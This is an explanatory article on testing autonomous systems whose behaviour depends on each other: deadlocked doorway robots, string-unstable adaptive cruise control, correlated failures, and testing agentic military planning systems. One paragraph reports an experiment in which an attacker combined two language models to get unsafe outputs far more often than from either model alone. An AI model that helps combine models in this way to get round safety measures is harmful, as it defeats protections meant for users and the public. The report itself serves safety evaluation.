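# Testing autonomous systems whose decisions depend on other autonomous systems

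## What makes one autonomous system's decisions depend on another's?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions from what it senses or is told, without step-by-step human commands. Driverless cars, delivery drones and warehouse robots are autonomous systems, and so are software agents built on large language models, the text-generating programs behind modern chatbots. Most of them operate alongside other autonomous systems. California alone has allowed up to 26 companies to test automated vehicles on its public roads, according to Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, and the airspace that different drone operators use already overlaps. The companies mostly develop their machines independently, but the machines have to coordinate on the spot. What a car should do at a junction depends on what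 the car opposite does, and vice versa. Systems are interdependent when each one's best action, or the action it actually takes, depends on the actions of the others. A tester who examines one machine by itself therefore sees only part of what determines the result.

### What a test consists of

The system under test is the one that the test is meant to support a claim about. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides any software test into four parts: an input, the system under test, the output, and an oracle, which is whatever decides if the output is correct. Its running example is a function that should return true for leap years. If the input is 1900 and the function returns false, the oracle has to decide whether false is correct. It is, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. The answer is well known for leap years, but for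 most real programs nobody has it in advance, a difficulty that software engineers call the oracle problem.

An autonomous system runs in a loop. It receives information about its surroundings through sensors or messages, plans an action, and carries it out through motors or calls to other software. The action changes the surroundings, and the system then observes the result, so testing it takes more than supplying an input. The system's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, whether an engineer wrote it or training produced it.

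Some loops are much easier to test than others. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a thermostat or a lift, whose designers can work out every possible interaction with the surroundings beforehand, with a chess program, whose designers cannot. The chess program needs what the paper calls a dynamic controller, which adapts to the opponent's moves as they come. The paper describes this behaviour as a two-player game between the controller and its environment, and places self-driving autopilots and drones in the same class. The description becomes quite literal when the environment contains a second dynamic controller, because each system then senses the other's actions and responds to them.

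Here, a partner is any other autonomous system whose actions the system under test responds to, whether or not the two share a purpose. A robot carrying the other end of a table is a partner, and so is an autonomous aircraft on a crossing course.

A scenario is the starting situation specified for a test, including the participants and their goals. In NASA's systems engineering guidance, an "operational scenario" is fuller: a step-by-step description of how a system should operate and interact with its users and other systems. With responsive partners, a tester can fix the starting situation but cannot write out the steps, because the systems' policies produce them. The group's joint behaviour is what it does from that start, described as one sequence of events.

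The same NASA guidance makes the usual distinction between verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need in the place where they will use it. A system can pass verification and fail validation, most easily when the specification describes one machine and includes little about the others it will meet. *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation* (Ferreira, Medvidović and colleagues, 2010) makes a related complaint about American military testing, that traditional programmes examined how the system under test interacted with other systems only at a very basic level, by trying the interactions that people expected.

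### Four routes of dependence

Dependence can reach a system by at least four routes, and one pair of systems often uses several at once.

The simplest cause is competition for space or another resource that only one system can use at a time. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robots in tight spaces, calls a doorway or a merge lane a capacity-one resource. Two robots compete for it when their best paths cross it at overlapping times. The robots need not communicate, since one can affect the other just by standing in the doorway. For most of a journey their paths are unrelated, and one robot's best move depends on the other's only at the bottleneck. The survey offers an influence score to measure this effect. The tester runs the scene, removes one robot, lets the others plan again, and adds up how far their control inputs differ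 between the two runs. A score of zero means that the removed robot did not affect how the others moved.

One system's decisions can also depend on messages from another. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a satellite network that searches wide areas and picks out particular objects. Suppose one satellite reports a ship and a second turns its sensor towards the reported position. The second satellite's action depends on whether the report arrives and on what it says, which the satellite may be unable to check. The kind of message also affects how much one system depends on another. *Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, lists perceptions, policies, completed actions and orders among the things that agents may exchange. A system that receives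 a partner's perceptions still decides for itself what to do, whereas one that obeys an order leaves that decision to the sender.

A system can also depend on a partner that it neither physically interacts with nor communicates with, if its planner predicts what the partner will do. *Multiagent Learning II*, another set of lecture slides, gives the standard calculation. For each of its possible actions, the system takes the value of that action combined with each thing the others might do, multiplies each value by the probability that its model assigns to the others doing that, and adds the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total.

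In a made-up example, a driverless car deciding whether to merge assigns +10 to a clean merge, −50 to a near-collision and 0 to staying in lane. If its model gives the car behind an 80% chance of making room, merging is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, and the car stays in lane. At 90%, merging is worth 4, and the car merges. The car behind may have behaved identically in both cases. The merging car responds to its model of the car behind, so it responds to the real car only as well as the model allows. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of cars, since four other cars with five possible actions each already have 625 joint actions. It multiplies those cars' probabilities together, which assumes that they choose independently, a questionable assumption when the cars are all predicting each other.

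The last source of dependence is a divided task, in which one system's output is another's input. Suppose one satellite searches a wide area and a second takes close-up images at the coordinates the first supplies. If the coordinates are wrong, the second satellite photographs empty sea, however good its camera is. Lanus and colleagues describe a smaller example inside a single satellite. An engineer installs off-the-shelf control software that was not designed for the range of values a particular sensor produces, and the combination may crash even though each part works as intended.

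Systems that share a goal tend to depend on each other more than rivals do. A robot that meets a rival at a doorway would manage fine if the rival vanished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells the philosopher David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who must synchronize their strokes to move at all. Machines that divide a task depend on each other in the same way, because none of them can complete it alone.

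If two systems can each do a whole job with probability 0.9, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.99. If the job is split so that each system must do an essential half, again with probability 0.9, the chance of success falls to 0.81. Even 0.81 is optimistic, because it assumes that the second system does its half equally well whatever the first hands over.

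Spare capacity weakens this dependence. Lanus and colleagues point out that different groups of satellites may be able to accomplish the same task. When a substitute is available, no single partner is indispensable, but the satellites must then coordinate to decide which of them steps in.

### Best response and convention

In game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on several parties, a system's best response is the best action it can take given what the others do. For example, a car's best response is to wait if the car opposite goes, and to go if the car opposite waits. Because the best response depends on what the other system does, testers cannot determine it from the system under test alone.

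Often several arrangements would suit everybody equally well, provided that all the parties use the same one. A convention is one such arrangement. *Convention for One Thought (2026)* describes the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account as arguably still the received view. On that account, a convention is a regularity of behaviour that solves a coordination problem in a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving on the right in the United States. This is a convention, unlike eating or sleeping, because driving on the left would have worked just as well if everyone did it. Li and colleagues apply the example to machines. Cars built to keep left are compatible with one another, and so are cars built to keep right, but a car from one group is incompatible with a car from the other, even though an inspector would find no fault in either car alone.

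In notation, number the systems 1 to n and write πᵢ for the policy of system i. Let uᵢ stand for how well things turn out for system i, for instance the negative of its travel time. Then

uᵢ = uᵢ(π₁, π₂, …, πₙ).

The outcome for system i depends on every system's policy, not just its own policy πᵢ. If π₋ᵢ denotes the policies of all the other systems, then a best response for system i is any πᵢ that maximizes uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ). In the driving convention, where the policies L and R mean driving on the left and on the right, u(L, L) = u(R, R) > u(L, R) = u(R, L).

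*Sequential Problems (2022)*, a textbook chapter, shows how to compute a best response to other systems. If their policies are fixed, the task becomes an ordinary single-agent problem in which their behaviour is part of the rule for how the world moves from one state to the next. This matters to testers because replacing one of the other systems can change that rule, even when the road, the weather and the system under test stay the same.

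A system's outcome can depend on other systems even when its decision does not. A robot whose only way to the third floor is a lift arrives later if another robot takes the lift first, but its best action is to queue in either case. The robot's payoff uᵢ varies with the other robots' policies π₋ᵢ, but its best response does not. Chandra and colleagues use the stricter criterion, linking two robots only if one's best response depends on the other's actions or state over some stretch of time.

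The order of the list can also matter, as in a chain of braking cars that Li and colleagues analyse. For example, two cars might be travelling 20 metres apart at 20 metres per second, each with a reaction delay of one second. One brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops within 25 metres of starting to brake; the other brakes at 5 and needs 40. In an emergency stop, the follower travels 20 metres, the length of the gap, before it starts braking. If the harder braker is behind, it stops with 15 metres to spare, but if it is in front, the other car hits it.

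### Two robots at a doorway

Two identical delivery robots approach opposite sides of a doorway wide enough for one. Each is programmed to wait two seconds and look again if another robot is in view, and otherwise to go through. A tester first tries each robot against a dummy robot scripted to stand in the doorway for five seconds and then roll away, whatever the robot being tested does. Both robots pass the test. Each waits three times, finds the way clear after six seconds and drives through.

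When the two robots meet face to face, each waits for the other forever. Small differences between their clocks do not help, because a robot whose timer runs fast just looks sooner, detects the other robot and starts waiting again. Both robots meet their specification, so verification finds no fault. An oracle that checks only for collisions also finds none, so the tester needs one with a time limit. Li and colleagues use such an oracle for simulated warehouse robots, which must avoid collisions and all reach their goals within ten times the longest planned journey. The two separate passes were sound evidence of how each robot behaves with a dummy, but a dummy does not wait for robots. A trial in self-play, with the robot facing a copy of itself, would have exposed the fault in seconds.

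The possible results of a single round look like this:

| | Robot B waits | Robot B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A waits** | Neither moves | B passes, then A |
| **Robot A advances** | A passes, then B | They meet in the doorway and back off |

When two robots each do best by doing the opposite of the other, identical robots in mirror-image positions will fail if their policies are deterministic, because the same rule applied to mirror-image observations gives both the same action. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock (2022)* analyzes a similar symmetry among three robots with identical controller settings and symmetric starts and goals. The robots cover equal distances at every step and stay at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Their collision-avoidance constraints then all become active at the same instant, before the robots deadlock. *A Survey on Open Problems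 for Mobile Robots (2011)* mentions three ways to break such symmetry: unique identifiers, direct communication and randomization.

Randomization is the simplest to add. In each round, each robot advances with probability p, independently of the other, and both back off if they meet. The probability that robot A advances while B waits is p(1−p), and the reverse is equally likely, so exactly one advances with probability 2p(1−p). The expected number of rounds until exactly one advances is 1/[2p(1−p)]. At p = 0.5 this is 2 rounds, or four seconds if each round lasts two seconds. At p = 0.1 it is about 5.6 rounds, or about eleven seconds.

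The expected wait is shortest at p = 0.5, though a designer might still prefer a lower value. At p = 0.9 the expected wait is 5.6 rounds, the same as at p = 0.1, but because both robots enter the doorway in 81% of rounds rather than both holding back. The expected number of such meetings before one robot gets through is p/[2(1−p)], which gives 4.5 at p = 0.9, 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.06 at p = 0.1. Robots with p = 0.5 would score best under an oracle that measures only delay, while those with p = 0.1 would score better under one that heavily penalizes near-contacts. The tester has to tolerate some long waits at any value of p, since even at p = 0.5 one encounter in 32 is unresolved after five rounds.

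The warehouse robots of Li and colleagues use a variant of this, yielding for one, two or three time steps with equal probability before they move to a free neighbouring cell. Two robots that start yielding together will draw different durations two times in three. *LIVEPOINT (2025)* describes a method without random draws. At every time step, the software computes how symmetric the encounter is from the angle between the robots' relative position and relative velocity. If a deadlock threatens, it changes speed as little as it can to break the tie.

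A fixed priority rule, such as "the lower serial number goes first", determines which robot goes in the first round, so the two never meet in the doorway. Each robot must know the other's number. The rule is also a convention, and "the higher number goes first" would work equally well, so two manufacturers might choose differently. If robot 3 follows the lower-first rule and robot 7 the higher-first rule, both advance, and with no random element they do so on every attempt. If their serial numbers are swapped, both wait, as they did before any rule was added.

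## Why can systems that pass their own tests fail together?

Engineers usually test each component of a complex machine alone, then the assembly, then the finished product in the field. Lanus and colleagues start from the "Vee" model, the standard picture of this process. Designers work down the left arm of the V, breaking the requirements for the whole into requirements for its parts and writing tests for each level. They then run those tests up the right arm, starting with the smallest parts.

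Each stage saves work for the next. Once a carmaker has shown on a test bench that a brake produces the right force, the test of the whole car does not need to measure that force again. It can instead check for problems that appear only once the parts are assembled, such as the car swerving under hard braking.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) identifies two conditions behind this saving. First, each part must behave in the assembly much as it did alone. Some differences are expected, which is why engineers run integration tests, but they must be limited and traceable to how the parts were joined. Second, engineers must know how the parts are coupled, so that they can work out what the whole will do from the parts and their specified interactions. Interdependence makes the differences large and the couplings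 hard to know.

### How interdependence breaks the two conditions

The two delivery robots used the same policies when they passed their tests with a dummy and when they later blocked the doorway. But a policy's results depend on what it observes, and each robot observed different things with the other robot than it had with the dummy.

The effect can be large even when the test includes some difficult partners. In an invented example, a driverless car mishandles one merge in 1,000 when the car behind makes room promptly, and one in five when the car behind hesitates. If the simulated traffic hesitates 1% of the time, the tester will measure a failure rate of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.3%. On a road where 30% of the cars behind hesitate, the same software's failure rate is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 6%. Surveying the road beforehand and copying its mix of drivers may not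 correct for this, because a merging car that creeps forward timidly may cause more of the cars behind to hesitate than the survey recorded.

The couplings between autonomous systems are also hard to test. In a conventional machine, engineers specify the interface between two components at design time, for example as a range of voltages, and testers can try the whole range. Between two autonomous systems, the coupling is an action or message that one system generates while running and the other interprets. A data standard may require a satellite to send coordinates in degrees, but it does not specify which coordinates the satellite will send or when. For the robots at the doorway, neither designer documented an interface at all, yet each robot waits because its camera shows the other waiting.

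### Eight assumptions about the thing being tested

Richard and colleagues examined what established military tests assume, and whether those assumptions hold for agentic systems used in command and control, the work of directing military forces. Agentic systems, typically built around a language model, pursue a goal by choosing their own steps, using software tools and keeping a memory. The researchers extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They kept only the eight assumptions that a description of a method stated or directly implied.

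| Assumption | What testers take for granted | What weakens it in an agentic system |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | The system composes new actions as it goes |
| Specifiable inputs | They know what information the system will receive | The system chooses its own sources |
| Fixed connections | The tools and other systems it uses stay as they were at deployment | It can gain tools and helper agents in service |
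| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | An early variation changes every later step |
| Current evidence | Results hold until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new version |
| Stable objective | The goal used to judge behaviour stays fixed | The system reorders its own priorities |
| Composability | Tests of parts support conclusions about the whole | The parts feed one another outputs generated at run time |
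| Supervisability | A human operator can understand the system and intervene in time | Speed and delegation leave less time to intervene |

Most of these assumptions can fail for a system working alone. Composability, which combines the two conditions of staged testing, is the assumption that directly concerns groups of systems.

The researchers describe the damage in terms of an assurance case, the reasoning that justifies confidence in a system. It consists of claims, evidence and an argument connecting them. For the doorway robots, the claim might be that a pair of them can share a building, and the evidence might be that each has passed a thousand trials with a dummy. The evidence is good, but the argument fails because it treats a pair of robots as two single robots. A project can therefore complete every test its procedures require and still have little reason to trust the group.

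### Four ways for the whole to depart from the parts

Emergent behaviour is joint behaviour that did not appear when the systems were tested separately. Richard and colleagues define the first of their four pathways, emergence within a system, more narrowly, as behaviour of the assembly that nobody can trace to a particular component. Emergent behaviour need not be harmful. Designers often combine several agents in the hope that the group will solve problems that no member could solve alone. The tester then has to show that the useful behaviour is reliable and the harmful behaviour is unlikely.

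They call another pathway joint inconsistency. In one of their scenarios, a planning system receives a campaign objective and divides the work among three subagents, which plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each returns a valid plan, but the plans may assume different timelines and different positions for the forces. For example, the supply plan might deliver fuel at noon while the strike plan has the aircraft leave at ten, and the intelligence plan might not photograph the target until eleven. Every plan would pass a test against its own assumptions, because the defect exists only once the planning system combines them.

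Human staff officers would previously have coordinated these plans by talking to one another, which also served as a check. When the coordinating agent takes over the exchange, that check disappears unless the designers replace it. A joint oracle could catch the conflict by comparing the times the three plans assume, but only if the plans state them.

Errors can also propagate when one agent treats another's mistake as fact, and the mistake can seem more certain each time an agent relays it. A "possible vessel" in a sensor report might become "vessel" in a summary and "hostile vessel" in a recommendation. According to research that Richard and colleagues cite, whether such an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

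The remaining pathway is configuration, the way designers connect the components. The same agents can do well when they all report to a coordinator and badly when they pass work down a chain. Richard and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which the choice of framework, the software that organizes the agents, affected performance about as much as the choice of model. Even thorough testing of the model therefore covers only part of what determines the result.

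Testing the systems together is necessary, but passing those tests does not necessarily show that they will work together in use. The number of possible joint tests grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the effect testers are looking for may be smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

This argument rests on a review of documents, about a dozen interviews and some illustrative scenarios. Nobody ran the three subagents. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly inferred the strain on established methods from the properties of agentic systems, and that classified programmes may already deal with some of the gaps. Their analysis gives good reasons not to assume that a system works as a whole because its parts pass their own tests, but it does not show how often that assumption is wrong.

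In a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two language models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked individually. The attacker chose the combination in order to cause harm, so the 43% figure does not estimate how often an ordinary team of agents would produce unsafe outputs. The result shows that safety measurements of single models may not hold for a pair.

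### An old problem in defence testing

American defence engineers met this problem before language-model agents existed. They use the term "system of systems" for a group of independently useful systems that work together to provide a further capability. *Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation Challenges* (Dahmann, Rebovich and colleagues, 2010) draws on the experience of engineers who worked on such groups to describe why they are hard to test. One of its examples is American ballistic missile defence, whose overall objective was to defend against enemy missiles of every range in every phase of flight. That objective was not yet a testable requirement. Engineers usually write testable requirements for the individual systems, so each system can meet its own without anyone having shown that the group meets the overall objective.

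Much of the difficulty the engineers describe is organizational. Each system has its own owner, budget, users and schedule, and its upgrades arrive when its owner finishes them. The owner expects to put an upgrade into service once it passes the system's own test. If a joint test then uncovers a problem, the owner is reluctant to hold back a system that works by its own standards. Some programmes use what the engineers call a "bus stop" approach, with regular dates for delivery and joint testing. A system that misses one date waits for the next, perhaps three months later.

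Dahmann and colleagues expected emergent behaviour to become more likely as the number and variety of systems grew, and thought full testing before deployment was often unrealistic. They recommended treating joint testing as a way to manage risk. Testers would concentrate on the interactions that matter most, combine live trials with simulations and results from the separate systems, and keep collecting data in service. This is sensible advice, but it means users will discover some of the joint behaviour.

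By 2018 the US Department of Defense was preparing training materials on ten testing challenges that autonomous systems create or make worse. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, set them out in a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organization that advises the American government. In paraphrase, they are:

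1. measuring what happens inside a machine's decision-making;
2. linking the performance of the whole to particular autonomous behaviours;
3. checking a machine's internal model of the world against reality;
4. designing operating procedures and training together with the machine;
5. measuring how far people trust it;
6. managing greater safety hazards, where a single error can be very costly;
7. finding weaknesses that an attacker could exploit;
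8. anticipating emergent behaviour;
9. predicting how a system will change after it enters service;
10. verifying and validating the data used to train it.

Items 2, 8 and 9 bear most directly on groups. Haugh and colleagues illustrate item 2 with a football or basketball team, where it can be very hard to tell which players, and which of their actions, are winning or losing the matches. A companion paper, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), reports that no general theory predicts which inputs will trigger emergent behaviour or what share of the possible inputs they make up. If the share is small, random trials will probably miss them. Item 9 becomes harder in a group because a system that keeps learning also changes the conditions its partners face.

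Haugh and colleagues discuss one remedy, a run-time monitor that watches a system in operation and triggers a safe response when bad behaviour is imminent. They note that engineers would have to verify and validate the safe response too. For interdependent systems, that should include testing it with partner systems, which will react to it as they would to any other action. The two robots blocked the doorway by waiting, which is a common safe response.

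Lanus and colleagues (2021) tried to turn these concerns into a method for planning tests. The Vee model assumes that engineers can list every requirement in advance and trace each one to a particular component, and that a system's behaviour changes after deployment only when somebody modifies it. All three assumptions are doubtful for a network of satellites that learn and can substitute for one another. Lanus and colleagues therefore extend the V with a T, for testing throughout operation, and a P, for a loop that feeds what operators learn into later tests and designs.

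At any point in this VTP model, the test planner considers three things. The "field of study" determines which kinds of expertise the test needs, since software, sensors and human operators call for different methods. The "hierarchy of test" identifies the level of the system under test, where each finished assembly becomes a component of the next level. For example, sensors and software make up a satellite, and satellites make up a constellation. "Test plan efficiency" concerns how much the planner can learn from the trials the budget allows. For the satellite network, the planner would first run the central controller through many cheap simulations of shipping traffic, then run fewer trials on real satellite hardware with simulated sensor inputs, and finally a small number with ground crews and the deployed constellation. The satellite network is a hypothetical example, and Lanus and colleagues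 say others would have to evaluate the framework on further cases.

### Failing at the same moment

Systems can also fail together without interacting. Sparrow and colleagues point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to have identical failure modes, so many of them might fail at once. They call these "coherent failures". They offer this as engineering judgement and give no measured rates.

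Suppose two inspection drones can each do the same job alone, so the mission fails only if both fail. In tests, each drone fails on 1% of missions. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 of missions, or one in 10,000. But suppose fog causes most of the failures. Fog occurs on 1% of missions, and each drone fails 80% of the time in fog and 0.2% of the time in clear air. Each drone still fails on about 1% of missions overall, but both fail on about 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 of missions, or one in 156, plus a negligible number in clear air.

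| Relation between the failures | One drone fails | Both drones fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.01% |
| Mostly caused by the same fog | 1% | 0.64% |
| Always simultaneous | 1% | 1% |

A tester who examines one drone measures 1% in every row, and so cannot tell which row applies. Finding out requires trials that expose both drones to the same conditions, or at least a record of the conditions in which each drone failed. In general, if each system fails with probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then

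P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

Multiplying the separate rates gives only the p² and leaves out the rest.

If each of 100 delivery robots in a fleet fails on 1% of days, the fleet will average one failure a day, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, ten or more robots will fail on the same day about once in 13 million days. If they always coincide, the whole fleet will stop on one day in 100 and have no failures on the others. A maintenance crew suited to one of these patterns would not suit the other.

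Systems that share a design fail simultaneously only if they also share a trigger, such as weather, a lost signal or a software update. Without one, two identical cars in different cities will exhibit the same fault at different times because they drive on different roads. Richard and colleagues add shared memory as a possible cause, since one change to it can shift the behaviour of every agent that uses it.

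Correlation between failures can also make success more likely. If two systems each succeed with probability 0.9 and always fail together, the chance of success is 0.9 whether the job needs one of them or both. Treating the failures as independent would give 0.99 when one system is a backup for the other, which is too high, and 0.81 when the task is divided between them, which is too low.

For agents built on one or two underlying models, Richard and colleagues suggest buying from different suppliers. This should reduce the number of shared faults, but it can make coordination harder, because copies of one system follow the same convention and systems from different suppliers may not. A buyer could then exchange a small risk that everything fails together for frequent small failures between mismatched systems.

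The formula for correlated failures cannot reliably predict joint failures when the systems interact, because their interaction can change p. Each doorway robot had a failure rate of zero in its own test. With p = 0, the formula gives a joint failure rate of zero for any value of ρ, yet the two robots fail every time they meet head-on.

### Why test the systems separately at all?

Lanus and colleagues give practical reasons to test components before testing the group, even though separate passes are weak evidence of how the group will behave. A single component has fewer possible inputs, its tests can often run automatically, and a program may be able to compute the correct answers for the test oracle. Trials of the whole mission cost more, and correct behaviour may be hard even to define. They therefore recommend testing components exhaustively where possible and the full group more sparsely.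 Finding faults early also saves engineers from having to trace them through the layers of a large system later.

Suppose ten robots take part in a joint trial, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing for internal reasons, such as a loose cable. The chance that none of them fails this way is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so internal failures spoil roughly four trials in ten. If testing each robot separately cuts its internal failure rate to 0.5%, about 95% of joint trials have no internal failures. The tester can then use most of these expensive trials to learn about interactions.

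Separate test results also provide a baseline. Richard and colleagues suggest comparing the assembled system's performance with what the tests of its components would predict, to estimate how much of the result comes from the assembly. If two warehouse robots each deliver 60 parcels an hour alone and together deliver 90, then sharing the warehouse reduces their combined output by 30 parcels an hour. Without the separate tests, the tester couldn't tell whether the robots were slow or were getting in each other's way.

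Lanus and colleagues hoped to predict the success of a whole mission from cheap, low-level tests, but they left this as an open research question. Such predictions would be especially valuable for satellites, because operators can change very little once the hardware is in orbit.

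## Can joint behaviour be predicted before the systems are run together?

Engineers can already make, for some groups of systems, the kind of prediction that Lanus and colleagues hoped for. They can calculate how a line of cars will behave from measurements of two of them, or prove that two systems will never collide if the controller of each meets a stated guarantee. Each prediction requires some knowledge of the other system. Precision is highest when engineers have measured how that system responds and lowest when they know only its goal.

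### Lines of cars on cruise control

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) measures the distance to the car ahead, usually with radar, and adjusts speed to keep a gap. The driver supervises, but the controllers respond to one another without the driver's help. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reports that most controllers aim for a constant time gap, so the distance grows in proportion to speed. Because each car responds only to the car ahead, this is one of the easiest forms of interdependence to analyse.

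Suppose the lead car slows briefly and then recovers. The amplification from one car to the next is the size of the follower's dip in speed divided by the size of the dip ahead of it. If this factor is g for every car, an initial dip d₀ becomes

dₙ = gⁿ d₀

after n followers. With g = 1.1, a dip of 2 m/s becomes 2 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 5.2 m/s, at the tenth follower. With g = 0.9 it shrinks to about 0.7 m/s. A line is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass along it. A tester who watched only the first follower would see a dip of 2.2 m/s instead of 2, and might reasonably ignore it.

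A common model of an ACC controller is

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed),

where the desired gap is a fixed distance plus the time gap T multiplied by the car's own speed. If k₁, k₂ and T are positive, a single car behind a steady leader settles at the right distance, a property called local stability. String stability is more demanding. For this controller, and ignoring delays, the general condition that Korbmacher and colleagues give reduces to

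k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2.

Every quantity in the formula describes one car following another, so engineers can estimate them all without assembling a long line.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, did this for seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. Over more than 1,200 miles of driving, a lead car made planned speed changes while the test car followed on ACC, and GPS receivers recorded both. The team then fitted the model, with an added sensor delay, to each car at its shortest and longest following settings. All fourteen combinations of car and setting were string unstable. Their fitted values give results between 0.30 and 0.90 in the simple condition above, far short of 2, and including the delay makes the condition harder to meet.

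The team then checked the calculation with eight cars. A computer-controlled leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and seven cars of one model followed at the shortest following-distance setting. Each braked more than the car in front. The last dropped below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its adaptive cruise control, which handed control back to the driver. The 6 mph dip had grown to 25 mph over seven cars, an average factor of about 1.23 per car.

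The fitted model correctly predicted that the slowdown would grow from car to car, but it underestimated by how much. In simulation, the last car slowed only to about 33 mph, which would have left its ACC switched on. The model therefore missed the most serious consequence of the instability, which was that a driver suddenly had to take over.

A string-unstable car can amplify some disturbances and damp others. With the fitted values for the car in the eight-car test, an oscillation with a 35-second cycle grows by a factor of about 1.28 at each car, while one with a 10-second cycle shrinks to about half its size. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, had already found that a 2015 luxury electric car's controller was string unstable, yet simulated lines of moderate length still damped some disturbances.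 A tester who tried only short, sharp dips in speed could miss the instability.

### Mixed cars and real roads

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested lines of commercial cars directly. Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) found instability after deliberate changes of speed and even after the slight disturbances caused by slopes in the road. Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021), in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, tested ten cars of different makes and engine types at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary. They compared each car's dip in speed with that of the second car in the line, and did not fit a model because its errors could have affected the result.

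On a nearly flat circular surface, a robotic lead car braked and sped up again while the others followed at 30 or 40 km/h. With every car's adaptive cruise control (ACC) at its shortest time gap, the typical dip in speed more than doubled between the second car and the last. At the longest gap it shrank by nearly half, and at the medium gap it hardly changed. On a second track with bends and hills, the leader held its speed, but the typical dip still grew at every setting. In one short-gap run there, the first follower slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h.

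Two differences between the studies may explain why Gunter and colleagues, unlike Ciuffo and colleagues on the flat track, found instability even at the longest settings. Gunter and colleagues calculated whether any small disturbance would grow, whereas Ciuffo and colleagues measured what happened to particular dips. The gaps also differed, at about two seconds for the longest settings in the American cars and more than four seconds for some of the European cars at 30 km/h.

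The formula is less reliable on hills because it assumes that a disturbance enters at the front of the line and passes backwards. A slope acts on every car, and each one also responds to the car ahead. On bends, some cars in the widely spaced lines lost sight of the car in front and accelerated towards their set speed, which was higher than the speed of the test. A linear model, in which doubling the input doubles the response, cannot represent a car losing sight of the one ahead, an ACC that switches off at 25 mph, or an emergency brake that cuts in.

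The model also assumes that cars brake and accelerate symmetrically, which some do not. The hybrid that Gunter and colleagues tested braked strongly but accelerated gently, and in one test the model's prediction of its distance from the leader was off by an average of 9.5 metres. The model further assumes that all the cars are identical. If five cars each multiply a dip by 1.2 and five each multiply it by 0.85, the dip at the end of the line is about 1.1 times the original, whichever group is in front. With the amplifying cars in front, however, it reaches 2.5 times the original in the middle of the line. A driver there might have to intervene even though the first and last cars see nearly the same disturbance.

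A later test found a car that never settled behind a leader at constant speed, although the usual calculation assumes that it will. *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2024) reports on three recent cars driven about 3,000 kilometres in Germany in November 2023. The speed of one rose and fell by about 0.9 m/s in a cycle of roughly 27 seconds. In a linear model, an oscillation dies away or keeps growing unless the parameters fall exactly on the boundary between the two, so a steady oscillation suggests something nonlinear in the controller. The effect on the car's own fuel use was about 1%, but when the team simulated lines of 20 cars whose leader oscillated in this way, the typical acceleration more than doubled. They warn that the simulation may exaggerate the effect, since real controllers probably ignore very small changes.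 On the road, however, the car behind the oscillating one failed to damp the oscillation.

Ciuffo and colleagues also suggest that some ACC systems may use information about more than one car ahead, in which case measurements of pairs would miss part of the controller's behaviour. In *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025), each follower is designed to use data from the two vehicles ahead, and the stability criterion limits its response to each of them to one half. Stability is thus predicted first, and the condition for it becomes a requirement for the controller. The paper applies the criterion to a four-vehicle line, in simulation and in an experiment. Korbmacher and colleagues report broad agreement that communicating systems outperform ordinary ACC, but they doubt that such systems will become widespread soon.

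### Proofs that rely on promises

When engineers cannot describe a partner with a few measured numbers, they may still be able to say what it will never do. In assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced, each component comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes this as ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩: whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies assumption A, the system also satisfies property P. The simplest rule for two components is:

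- M₁ guarantees P if its surroundings satisfy A;
- M₂ satisfies A;
- therefore M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

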